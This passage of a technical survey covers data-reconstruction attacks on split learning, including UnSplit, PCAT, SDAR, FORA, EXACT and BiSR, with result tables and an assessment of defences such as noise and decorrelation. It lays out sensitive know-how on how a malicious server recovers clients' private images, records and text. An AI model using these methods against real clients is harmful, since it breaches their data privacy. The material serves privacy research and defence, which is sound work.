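Every attack that Zhu and colleagues compared needs auxiliary data or some knowledge of the client model. They leave open whether anyone can attack split learning with neither. Their intuition is that recovering $X$ just by observing $f(X)$ would be "very challenging, if not impossible", because the server would have to invert an unknown function on an unknown domain. The argument above turns much of this intuition into a proof. (A federated server escapes the difficulty because it always has the model.)

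Later work on split learning doesn't seem to have answered the question. The passive attacks that *LightSplit* reviewed in May 2026 still divide the same way. UnSplit uses the architecture, while FORA and SDAR train on auxiliary data. Xu and colleagues designed FORA to work without any knowledge of the client's structure, but it still uses a dataset from the same domain. *Guarding the Middle* (2026), a defence paper, assumes that the server knows the architecture and has similar data.

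The closest answer comes from work on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or passages. Early attempts to match two sets of embeddings without known pairs were unreliable. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) reports tests of MUSE, a program that looks for a linear map between two sets of word embeddings. MUSE found perfect alignments when the same algorithm had produced both sets from separate samples of Wikipedia. It failed when different algorithms had produced them, even though a method trained on known word pairs found a suitable linear map.

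By 2025, researchers could do much better with embeddings of whole passages. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated embeddings from one model's space into another's without paired examples or access to the encoders. An attacker who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model can use this method to classify the documents and infer some of their attributes. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) describes a simpler version that uses linear maps.

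This attacker has neither the victim's model nor the victim's documents, but it relies on a well-supported conjecture that separately trained text models arrange the same meanings in similar ways. It also needs embeddings of other texts from a model it knows. Applying this idea to split learning would be harder because both papers deal with finished models that summarise a whole text in one vector, whereas a split-learning client sends the output of its early layers, which change at every training step.

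### What counts as knowing nothing

The open question depends on how much general knowledge the word "neither" allows. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, assume no dataset. But when UnSplit searches for an image, it minimises the mismatch with the activations plus a penalty called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

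Here $v$ is the difference in brightness between a pixel and the one below it, and $h$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right.

The penalty encodes the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. In a single row of four pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the differences between neighbours add up to 0.3. Reordering the pixels as 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 raises the total to 0.7. The penalty therefore counts against any $p$ that scrambles pixels, as a dataset of photographs otherwise would. It is less effective than a dataset because a picture with red and blue swapped is exactly as smooth as the original, and a blank picture is smoother than either.

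Other attacks need more or less knowledge of this kind. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious federated server has no auxiliary dataset and knows nothing about the data beyond the range of each input feature. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes an attack on already trained split models that relies on a pretrained image generator. The attacker needs no photographs of its own, but a generator trained on faces gives it much of the information it would get from a collection of faces, so it is hard to separate general knowledge from auxiliary data.

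The answer therefore depends on how strictly one reads the question. A server cannot reconstruct the inputs if it does not even know whether the activations come from photographs or blood tests, and has no reason to prefer one client model over another, because every $p$ remains possible. Such a server would be unusual, since the parties normally agree on the task before training. It is still an open question whether a server can reconstruct the inputs when it knows they are, say, chest X-rays, but has no X-rays of its own and no idea how the client's layers are built.

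## Auxiliary data: learning to undo the client's model

An auxiliary dataset contains inputs but lacks the activations that the client model $f$ would produce from them. The server approximates these activations by training a simulator, a network that imitates $f$, and running the auxiliary inputs through it. The server then trains a decoder on the resulting pairs of inputs and activations.

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, built an attack of this kind for a server that follows the protocol. Zhu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure independently. Write $X'$ and $Y'$ for a batch of auxiliary inputs and their labels, $\tilde f$ for the simulator and $\tilde f^{-1}$ for the decoder. One training step then runs like this:

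1. The server carries out the ordinary protocol step on the client's activations, $Z = f(X)$, and labels, $Y$, and updates $g$.
2. The server passes $X'$ through $\tilde f$ and then through $g$, computes the loss $\ell(g(\tilde f(X')), Y')$, and updates only $\tilde f$.
3. It trains the decoder to turn $\tilde f(X')$ back into $X'$.
4. It applies the decoder to the client's activations, which gives the reconstruction $\hat X = \tilde f^{-1}(Z)$.

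Step 2 is the reason to expect $\tilde f$ to resemble $f$ at all. The server trained $g$ on the client's activations, so $g$ gives right answers only for inputs in roughly the form that $f$ produces. A simulator that gets good results through $g$ therefore has to produce activations in a similar form.

Gao and Zhang measured how much $g$ contributes, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits and a server with ten images, one per digit. A network trained on those ten images alone classified 51.33% of the test digits correctly. A simulator trained against the finished $g$ reached 83.05%, and one trained alongside the client, against each successive version of $g$, reached 90.7%. The real model, trained on 60,000 images, reached 99.18%. Besides reconstruction, the server can use such a simulator as a working copy of the client's layers and sell predictions without sharing the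 revenue with the client.

PCAT refines the plain procedure. The server picks auxiliary examples with the same labels as the client's current batch, and it skips the first hundred or so batches, when $g$ is still unstable. After decoding, the server adjusts each reconstructed image until the simulator's activations for that image match the ones the client sent.

### Right labels, wrong activations

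Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on deeper client models than Gao and Zhang had used. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, which they divided between client and server. The model was ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image network built from nine blocks. The split level is the number of blocks the client runs. At level 7, the client runs 15 layers and the server runs five.

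Reconstructions are scored by mean squared error, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A blank picture in CIFAR-10's average colour scores about 0.063. PCAT's error was 0.0237 at level 4 and 0.0568 at level 7, the deepest client, where it did little better than the blank picture.

At level 7, the plain version's decoder accurately inverted the simulator but not the client, even though the simulator did as well on the auxiliary images as the client did on its own images. Zhu and colleagues argue that the simulator overfits because the server trains it only on auxiliary data, so it learns to process those images differently from the client.

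The four-weight client from the previous section shows how a simulator can get every label right with the wrong activations. That client computes $z = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$. Suppose that $g$ outputs $z_1 - z_2$, which equals $x_1$, so only the first number in the record matters for the label. Every simulator of the form

$$\tilde f(x) = \big((1+a)\,x_1 + c\,x_2,\;\; a\,x_1 + c\,x_2\big)$$

gives the same output through $g$, whatever $a$ and $c$ are. Take $a = 0$ and $c = 5$. The matching decoder turns the activations $(3, 1)$ into $(2,\, 0.2)$, while the true record is $(2, 1)$. The server gets the number that the task depends on and misses the other.

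The same thing probably happens with photographs. The label "ship" gives little information about the colour of the sea, and a $g$ with few layers puts few constraints on how the simulator encodes that colour.

### SDAR's two discriminators

The plain attack does not use the client's real activations in training, although the server holds thousands of them. SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization) uses them to constrain the simulator, an idea taken from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given item is genuine.

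SDAR's first discriminator, $d_1$, compares activations. Let $\mathrm{BCE}(q, 1) = -\log q$ and $\mathrm{BCE}(q, 0) = -\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the discriminator's estimate. The server updates $d_1$ to give low scores to the simulator's activations and high scores to the client's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d_1} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(\tilde f(X')), 0\big) + \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(Z), 1\big)$$

The simulator's loss gets an extra term that falls as $d_1$ rates its activations more genuine:

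$$\mathcal{L}_{\tilde f} = \ell\big(g(\tilde f(X')), Y'\big) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(\tilde f(X')), 1\big)$$

In the four-weight example, this extra information is almost enough. Assume as before that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The client's second activation then has variance 1, while the simulator with $c = 5$ produces a variance of 25, which a discriminator can easily detect. Matching the variances of both activations forces $a = 0$ and $c = \pm 1$. The right sign gives $(2, 1)$ and the wrong one $(2, -1)$. If $x_2$ is not symmetric around zero, its skew determines the sign. Covariances alone left a whole rotation undetermined in the previous section, and $g$ alone leaves $a$ and $c$ free, but together they leave only the sign of $c$ undetermined.

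The second discriminator, $d_2$, compares images. The server trains it to separate its own photographs from the decoder's reconstructions of private ones, and adds a matching term to the decoder's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{d_2} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(\tilde f^{-1}(Z)), 0\big) + \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(X'), 1\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\tilde f^{-1}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(X', \tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(X'))\big) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(\tilde f^{-1}(Z)), 1\big)$$

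MSE is the mean squared error. The server cannot compute it for private images because it lacks the originals, but it can still push their reconstructions to look like real photographs. In vanilla split learning, the server also feeds the labels to the decoder and both discriminators.

With $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$, SDAR's error at level 7 was 0.0212, against PCAT's 0.0568. Even PCAT's result at level 4 was slightly worse than SDAR's at level 7. Zhu and colleagues then removed the parts of SDAR one at a time:

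| Version of SDAR (CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, level 7) | Error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| Labels not fed to the decoder and discriminators | 0.0229 |
| Without $d_2$ (images) | 0.0234 |
| Without $d_1$ (activations) | 0.0579 |
| Without either discriminator | 0.0607 |

Nearly all the gain comes from $d_1$. The tiny weight on $d_2$ may explain why $d_2$ contributes so little. Without the discriminators, SDAR does no better than PCAT, which supports the claim that the two attacks are otherwise similar.

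PCAT's code was not public at the time of the comparison, so Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They list label matching and the late start among its features but not the final adjustment of each image. If they left it out, that may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because the adjustment relies on the simulator, which is the part that goes wrong.

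SDAR also takes little compute. On half of a data-centre graphics processor, a training step with SDAR took 0.174 seconds, compared with 0.132 for PCAT. UnSplit, which searches for each batch of images separately, took almost two hours.

### When the server has no labels from the client

In U-shaped split learning, the client also keeps the last layers, $h$, and the labels. The server therefore trains a second simulator, $\tilde h$, to stand in for $h$. It uses $\tilde h$ to guess the private labels and to train $\tilde f$.

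This makes overfitting worse, because $\tilde h$ and $\tilde f$ can now adapt to each other. SDAR counters the overfitting by having the server replace each auxiliary label, with probability $p$, by one drawn at random from all the classes. With ten classes and $p = 0.2$, about 18% of the labels end up wrong, since a random draw sometimes returns the original. The simulators can no longer fit the auxiliary set perfectly by memorising it and do better by learning general patterns.

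On CIFAR-10 at level 7, SDAR's error was 0.0247, close to its result in the vanilla protocol, and it inferred 98.71% of the private labels correctly. PCAT inferred 15.45% of the labels correctly, where guessing would get 10%, and its images had an error of 0.0947, worse than a blank picture. Without label flipping, SDAR's label accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that the two simulators had learned the same consistent but wrong naming of the classes.

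Label inference is harder with more classes. SDAR correctly inferred 73.83% of the labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 37.19% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

The U-shaped results are probably slightly optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues tried several values of $p$ and $\lambda_1$ for each dataset and network and report the best. A real server cannot measure its error on images it has never seen, so it could not choose the best setting this way. Zhu and colleagues reply that the server can run the attack with every setting and keep all the reconstructions. This is fair for photographs, where a person can see which set looks right, but it would be harder with blood-test results. In the vanilla protocol, they used one setting for every experiment.

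### How much data, and how similar

"The attacker has auxiliary data" covers several separate assumptions, and the experiments vary them separately.

**Size.** Zhu and colleagues began with as many auxiliary images as private ones and then cut the auxiliary set down. SDAR's error at level 7 rose as follows:

| Auxiliary set as a share of the private set | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
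| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.0212 | 0.0225 | 0.0232 | 0.0248 | 0.0297 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PlainNet-20 | 0.0419 | 0.0458 | 0.0557 | 0.0605 | 0.0650 |

PlainNet-20 is ResNet-20 without the connections that skip over layers. With five per cent of the CIFAR-10 set, at most 1,500 images, SDAR still had about half the error of PCAT with the full set. The second row is the least favourable of the eight combinations of dataset and network, and using the smaller set weakens the attack more there.

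On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues removed whole classes from the server's auxiliary set. Removing five barely changed the error, and removing ten raised it from 0.0220 to 0.0329. These errors are averaged over all 100 classes, so the error on the ten removed classes could be much higher, although the sample reconstructions remain recognisable.

**Extra classes.** SDAR and PCAT cannot use auxiliary images from classes outside the client's task, because $g$ has no output for them. A server with labels can discard those images, but if its collection shares no classes with the client's, it has none left to use. Neither attack can therefore use CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

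Both attacks need labelled auxiliary data for step 2. Feeding labels to the decoder is a separate use of labels, and it proved almost unnecessary in the ablation.

**Overlap with the private data.** Contrary to its critics' claims, PCAT doesn't depend on leaked records, though some of its best-known results do. In the original paper, Gao and Zhang assume that the server collects its examples from public sources, and they set aside a separate pool for the case in which none of the server's examples belong to the client. But in their first set of results, PCAT nearly matched the real model's accuracy using 5 to 250 examples per class from the client's own training set. Zhu and colleagues gave their version of PCAT the same non-overlapping data as SDAR.

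SDAR's least tested assumption is that the server's auxiliary data has a similar distribution to the client's private data. Its auxiliary and private images are two parts of one dataset, gathered by the same people in the same way. A server that collected its own images would rarely match the client's data so well.

### FORA: the same kind of data from another source

FORA, the attack by Xu and colleagues, addresses this directly. It uses neither labels nor $g$. The server trains its simulator (which they call a substitute client) only to produce activations distributed like the client's, by minimising

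$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} + \big\| \phi(\tilde f(X')) - \phi(f(X)) \big\|_{\mathcal H}$$

The first term comes from a discriminator much like $d_1$. The second is a standard statistical distance between two samples. The map $\phi$ uses kernel functions, which measure similarity, to represent each batch of activations as one point in a high-dimensional space $\mathcal H$, where two points are close when their batches have similar distributions. When training ends, the server trains the decoder and applies it to the activations from the final round.

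Since FORA doesn't involve the task, it needs no matching classes and works unchanged in the U-shaped protocol. It also doesn't use the information $g$ provides, so it probably depends more on the structure of image networks to rule out wrong simulators.

Xu and colleagues used 5,000 images from CINIC-10 to attack a client that trained on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes that mixes in shrunken photographs from another source. They removed any images that appear in both collections. For faces, the client trained on 162,770 pictures from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the server had 10,000 from FFHQ, a separate collection. They scored results with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

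With the model cut at the second of four possible points, FORA scored 0.830 on CIFAR-10, while a version of PCAT that had 5% of the client's own training images scored 0.642. Reducing the auxiliary set to 1,000 images lowered quality only slightly. The score fell to 0.732 when the auxiliary set contained animals but no vehicles, and to 0.768 when it contained vehicles but no animals.

To test how much the source of the auxiliary images matters, Xu and colleagues repeated the attack with images from the client's own dataset. The score barely changed on CIFAR-10 (0.832), but on faces it rose from 0.476 to 0.777. They suggest that the attack is sensitive to differences in how the makers of face datasets sample and align the pictures. The lower figure is more realistic for a defender, because a server with its own collection of faces is in the same position as the attacker with FFHQ.

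FORA also works less well on deeper client models. At the last cut point on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.030, so the reconstructions were useless. SDAR worked on a 15-layer client, but it is hard to say which attack is stronger because the two papers use different networks and neither tests the other's attack.

### Can a hundred images be enough?

Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, report that an attacker with only 100 auxiliary images can beat one with none. Their setting is easier for the attacker because the model has finished training, so $f$ no longer changes, and the attacker can run its own inputs through $f$. It therefore has genuine input-output pairs and needs no simulator. The study measures how much data it takes to train the decoder when the attacker can obtain such pairs directly.

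The client in this study sends only the largest 5% of its activations, to save bandwidth. Each message contains the positions of these activations and their values. Hoefler and colleagues sent the two parts separately. On Tiny ImageNet, a decoder trained on the positions alone reached an SSIM of 0.428, compared with 0.435 for the whole message. The values, placed at random positions, gave 0.145, the same score the dataset's average picture would get.

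They then varied the size of the auxiliary set, using positions only. The decoder scored 0.173 with 100 images and 0.414 with 100,000. They compared it with an attacker that knows the client's weights but has no images, and searches for an input whose largest activations fall in the right places. This attacker scored 0.059. The 100-image decoder scored well above that, but so did the average picture, which was not far below 0.173. The low score of the attacker without images reflects its search method, which suits numerical values better than a list of positions, more than the worth of a hundred photographs.

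The study gives stronger evidence on missing classes. A decoder trained on one set of classes scored 0.423 on images from different classes and 0.405 on new images from the classes it was trained on. To undo a known client model, a decoder seems to need general knowledge of what photographs look like, but has little need for training images of the same subjects. On faces, a face-recognition program used the reconstructions from positions alone to pick the right person out of 211 in 20.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing, although the decoder had never seen any of those people.

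### Would a real server have such data?

The size of the auxiliary dataset is the easiest condition to meet. On CIFAR-10, SDAR and FORA each needed only about a thousand suitable images, a modest requirement for a company that runs a machine-learning service.

How closely a server's auxiliary data can resemble the client's depends on the field. Anyone can download large sets of faces, street scenes or chest X-rays. Similar data is harder to find for a server that trains a fraud model on one bank's transactions, because other banks do not publish theirs and may record different columns, though the server may have kept data from other banks it served. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a server could also use synthetic data, but their experiments do not include any. The labels that SDAR needs are easy to get for pictures of cats and ships but harder to get if a radiologist has to supply them,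 so FORA is the more plausible threat to a hospital that uses the U-shaped protocol.

All of these experiments use images, mostly small ones. They support the conclusion that split learning with a shallow client does not protect ordinary images from a server with a similar collection, but they provide much weaker evidence about medical scans or tables of customer data.

### Defences that alter the activations

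A client's simplest defense is to keep more layers, since every attack here weakens with depth. Zhu and colleagues tested this up to split level 9, where the server holds only 650 parameters, and SDAR's error was still falling as training went on. At that level the client does nearly all the work, which defeats the purpose of split learning. Narrower layers also help. Doubling the number of filters in each layer generally made SDAR more accurate, because the client then sends more numbers about each image.

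Decorrelation changes the training objective. The client adds a penalty for statistical dependence between its inputs and its activations:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(g(f(X)), Y) + \alpha\, \mathrm{dCor}(f(X), X)$$

Here dCor is the distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other options are dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and adding random noise to the activations or to the gradients the client uses to update $f$. The table reports errors against SDAR, where higher is better for the client, and SSIM against FORA, where lower is better.

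| Defence | Attack and data | Reconstruction, before and after | Model accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation, $\alpha = 0.4$ | SDAR, CIFAR-100 | error 0.0220, 0.0414 | 96.3%, 94.3% (training) |
| Decorrelation, $\alpha = 0.8$ | SDAR, CIFAR-100 | error 0.0220, 0.0433 | 96.3%, 74.6% (training) |
| Dropout, rate 0.8 | SDAR, CIFAR-100 | error 0.0220, 0.0250 | 96.3%, 40.2% (training) |
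| Decorrelation, $\alpha = 0.8$ | FORA, CIFAR-10 | SSIM 0.830, 0.563 | 71.3%, 69.7% (test) |
| Noise on gradients, $\varepsilon = 10$ | FORA, CIFAR-10 | SSIM 0.823, 0.621 | 69.7%, 61.9% (test) |
| Noise on activations, scale 5 | FORA, CIFAR-10 | SSIM 0.830, 0.394 | 71.3%, 70.6% (test) |
| Noise on activations, scale 2 | FORA, CelebA | SSIM 0.476, 0.140 | 91.9%, 92.4% (test) |

Dropout fails because the server can apply the same dropout to its simulator. Zhu and colleagues likewise let SDAR adapt to decorrelation by adding the penalty to the simulator's loss, and conclude that decorrelation is not a viable defence. Their results are more favourable to it than that conclusion implies. At $\alpha = 0.4$, SDAR's error nearly doubles, to about the level that PCAT reaches against an undefended client, while training accuracy falls by two points. Test accuracy could fall by more.

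Xu and colleagues also describe all three defences they tried as having limited impact, but adding noise to the activations more than halved FORA's score and barely reduced accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 model was only 71% accurate without the noise, so a better-trained model might lose more accuracy from the same noise. An attacker who knew about the noise could also train its decoder on noisy activations, which might recover some of FORA's lost score.

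Neither kind of noise gives the guarantee that differential privacy would give if applied to the activations themselves. Zhu and colleagues argue that split learning cannot achieve this guarantee. It would require the activations to stay almost the same whatever the input, and a server that receives nearly identical activations for every image cannot learn to classify them.

Hoefler and colleagues test sending fewer activations as a defence. Dropping 95% of them reduced the SSIM of the decoder's reconstructions only from 0.559 to 0.435. Randomising the activations' positions would hide the image, but the server's accuracy would collapse.

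*LightSplit* shrinks the message differently. The client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix that reduces, say, 8,192 numbers to 1,024. The server knows the matrix and can map the result back to the original size, but it cannot recover what the projection discarded. Against SDAR at level 4 in the U-shaped protocol, an eightfold reduction lowered SSIM from 0.832 to 0.524, and a 32-fold reduction lowered it by 58%. Accuracy, measured on a larger network than the one under attack, fell by 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence has no formal guarantee.

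*LightSplit* combines the projection with a penalty that pulls each class's activations towards their average, making individual examples harder to tell apart. A server can still recover that average. This reveals little when the class is "ship", but in a face-recognition model each class is one person, so the average is a picture of that person.

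## Knowledge of the client's model: dimensions, architecture, weights

In the SDAR and PCAT experiments so far, Zhu and colleagues let the server build its simulator from the same layers as the client model. A real server could know less, or much more. It always knows the dimensions of $f$, because it receives the activations and has agreed with the client on the kind of input. It may also know the architecture, the published weights the client started from, or the client's current weights.

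### Only the dimensions

Zhu and colleagues repeated both attacks with a server that knew only the dimensions. The real model was still ResNet-20, but the server simulated it with a stack of plain convolutional layers with the right input and output sizes. The table gives the reconstruction errors on CIFAR-10.

| Split level | SDAR, architecture known | SDAR, dimensions only | PCAT, architecture known | PCAT, dimensions only |
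|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 | 0.0237 | 0.0257 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 | 0.0337 | 0.0289 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 | 0.0382 | 0.0433 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 | 0.0568 | 0.0545 |

Not knowing the architecture raises SDAR's error by about a fifth at every level. At level 7, this increase is slightly larger than the one caused by removing nine tenths of its auxiliary images. PCAT does slightly worse at two levels and slightly better at the other two, but none of these changes is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. PCAT's simulator imitates the client's model poorly even with the right layers, which may be why using the wrong layers does no further harm.

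A substitute network works because the server uses the simulator only to produce activations for training the decoder. The simulator has to give roughly the same outputs as the client for ordinary photographs, but it can compute them with different layers. The four-weight client from the earlier sections computes $z = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ in one layer. Suppose the server wrongly guesses two layers with three values in between. The first layer can compute $(x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)$, and the second can output the third of these values followed by the second. This simulator has twelve weights instead of four, but it produces the same activations as the client, so the same decoder inverts both. The server's layers $g$ and SDAR's discriminator push the simulator towards the right outputs whatever its structure. Giving the simulator the same layer structure as the client probably makes training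 more likely to settle on the same function, which would explain the remaining fifth.

The server in this test could still infer much about the client's model. It held the last layers of a ResNet-20, which strongly suggest what the first ones look like, and its simulator was a convolutional network, the natural choice for photographs. The shape of the activations gave it more information. At level 7 they arrive as 64 grids of 8 by 8 numbers for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, so the client must have halved the width and height twice. Zhu and colleagues did not test a simulator of an unsuitable type.

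### The architecture and no data

In UnSplit, the server has no dataset and uses only the client model's architecture and a general preference for smooth images. Erdoğan and colleagues imagine a researcher who designs the network and runs the server while health-care providers train it on their records.

The server searches for an image and a set of weights that together reproduce the activations $z$ of one private image:

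1. It sets up a copy of the client's architecture, $\tilde f$, with random weights $\tilde\theta$.
2. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts a guessed image $\tilde x$ by gradient descent to reduce $\mathrm{MSE}(\tilde f(\tilde\theta, \tilde x),\, z) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde x)$, where TV is the total variation penalty on rough images.
3. It holds the image fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce $\mathrm{MSE}(\tilde f(\tilde\theta, \tilde x),\, z)$.
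4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

Erdoğan and colleagues alternate between image and weights because changing both in a single step often gave poor results.

This search can match the client's output without recovering the right input. For example, suppose the client has a single weight and computes $z = wx$ with $w = 2$ and $x = 3$, so the server sees 6. If the server's random starting weight is 1, step 2 sets the guessed input to 6, and step 3 changes nothing because $1 \times 6$ already matches. A starting weight of 3 would have led to an input of 2. UnSplit may do better on real images because the activations of a shallow convolutional layer are filtered copies of the picture, so the outlines can survive a wrong guess at the filters.

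Erdoğan and colleagues tested UnSplit on small networks of convolutional and fully connected layers, which they split after each of the first six layers. The mean squared error, averaged over the six depths, was 0.084 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.149 for small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 0.083 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error is worse than the 0.063 of a blank picture, if their pixel values also run from 0 to 1. Yet they judge recovered digits and clothes to be of high quality at errors of about 0.08 and 0.18. A picture with the wrong brightness can have a high mean squared error and still be recognisable. The search cannot determine brightness, because doubling a linear layer's weights and halving the picture's brightness gives the same activations.

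The attack also produces a copy of the client's layers. With one layer on the client, the copy classified 97.45% of test digits correctly, compared with 98% for the real model. With six layers, it classified 63.3% correctly. On CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell from 58.03% with one layer to 18.54% with six, compared with 71% for the real model.

One of their comparisons gives a rough measure of how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. They counted the inputs an attacker with black-box access would have to send through the client model to match UnSplit's image quality. The count ranged from 12, for digits and a one-layer client, to 76, for clothing and a four-layer client. A split-learning server cannot make such queries, but a single leaked batch of private records would probably help it more than UnSplit does.

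UnSplit failed on ResNet-20 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where the shallowest client had nine layers. The deepest client in Erdoğan and colleagues' tests had six, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. UnSplit seems to work only on clients that change the image very little.

UnSplit is also slow. At level 7, its training step took 6,930 seconds, about 40,000 times as long as SDAR's. Each step covers a batch of 128 images, so UnSplit took about 54 seconds per image. Erdoğan and colleagues report one to five minutes per image on a personal computer. At the level 7 speeds, one pass through the client's 30,000 private images would take UnSplit about 19 days and SDAR about 41 seconds. A server that wants a single patient's scan could still use UnSplit, so the attack's failure on deeper clients is the more serious limitation.

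A second part of UnSplit infers labels when the client keeps only the network's last layer. The server makes a random copy of that layer, tries every possible label, and picks the one whose gradient best matches the gradient from the client. In Erdoğan and colleagues' tests it was right every time. For the usual classification loss, the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is

$$(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y])\, a$$

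Here $a$ is the layer's input, which the server computed, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y$ is the true label. The bracket is negative only for the true class, whatever the weights are, so a copy of the layer with random weights shows the same pattern. The method needs the gradient of one example at a time. In Erdoğan and colleagues' version, it also compares gradients for the layer's weights, but a client in the U-shaped protocol normally sends only the gradient for the layer's input.

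### The exact weights

A server that knows the client's current weights has to guess only the private data, not the weights as well. Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues (2023) study such a server in *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning*, using an attack on tabular data called EXACT ("Exhaustive Attack for Split Learning"). The server has some features for each person and sends the client its activations, $a$. The client combines these with its private features, computes the loss against private labels, and returns the gradient at the cut, $\partial L / \partial a$.

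The server computes the gradient that every possible combination of the person's private features and label would produce under the known weights, and keeps the combination whose gradient is closest to the one it received. If the private columns are a blood type with four values, an age band with ten and a yes-or-no answer about smoking, and the label has two values, there are $4 \times 10 \times 2 \times 2 = 160$ candidates, which a computer can check almost instantly. Each additional column multiplies the number of candidates, so the method suits short tables of categories but is impractical for photographs.

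Zhu and colleagues call EXACT's assumption extremely strong, though it holds in split federated learning if one company runs both servers. Qiu and colleagues add that the assumption can be loosened to cover secure aggregation, where the attacker learns only the final weights, after training ends.

### When the starting weights are public

The image models in these experiments started from random weights, which the server never saw. But few organisations can train a large language model from scratch, so a hospital that wants one for its own records fine-tunes an existing model. If the hospital cannot run the whole model, it keeps the first few layers (the head) and the last few (the tail), and a provider runs the body in between. The provider usually supplied the model, so it has the original weights of every layer, including those the hospital keeps. Such a provider is the semi-white-box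 attacker in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, built an attack called BiSR. It relies on what researchers call the "not-too-far" property, the premise that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the published layers are a good stand-in for the client's.

Small differences matter even less for text than for images, because text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Suppose the published client is the four-weight layer, and fine-tuning has changed it to

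$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & 0.99 \\ 0.01 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A token with embedding $(2, 1)$ now produces the activations $(3.03, 1.03)$. The server inverts them with the published weights and gets $(2.00, 1.03)$. In a photograph, this would be a slight error in one pixel, but with text the server looks up the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, $(2, 1)$, and recovers the token exactly.

In a real model each activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the server cannot simply look tokens up one by one. BiSR has two main stages:

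1. The server runs auxiliary texts through the published head, which gives it pairs of texts and activations. It trains an inversion network on them and applies it to the client's activations to get a first draft of the private text. Chen and colleagues call this stage SIP.
2. It improves the draft by searching for text that would also produce the gradients it observed during training.

The server gets its pairs from the published head, so it doesn't need to train a simulator. Chen and colleagues found that the second stage helps most when the auxiliary texts come from a different dataset or when the client adds noise to its activations. Another component, NaMoE, adapts the attack to noise of unknown strength.

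### What attacks on language models require

*PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists what six published attacks on split fine-tuning need. Three recover text, and the other three infer a private attribute of the writer, such as gender or location.

| Attack | Target | Model access | Gradients | Activations | Labels | Labelled auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | Text | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
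| Gradient inversion | Text | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Embedding matching | Text | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trained classifier | Attribute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-based inference | Attribute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clustering | Attribute | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Two of the entries seem to understate what the attacker needs. Embedding matching compares each activation with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, which are the model's first layer, so the attacker needs at least that layer. For clustering, Liu and colleagues write that the attacker uses labelled auxiliary data to work out which group has which attribute, although they list no auxiliary data for it in their table. All six attacks therefore seem to need some of the model's weights, which the attacker can get from a public starting model.

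PrivTune is a defence, which Liu and colleagues test against an attacker that knows all the client's layers and weights. This is realistic in their design because the provider supplies the client's layers, which stay frozen during fine-tuning. The client adds noise that makes each token look like one of its more distant neighbours in meaning, with less noise on the tokens that matter most to the task. On a film-review dataset with the model RoBERTa, this held text recovery to 10% of cases and lowered accuracy by 3.33 points. Liu and colleagues compare defences by their accuracy at a given rate of successful attacks, so the 10% is an operating point. Their attacker doesn't know what kind of noise the client uses, and one that did might recover more.

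### Recovering prompts and responses

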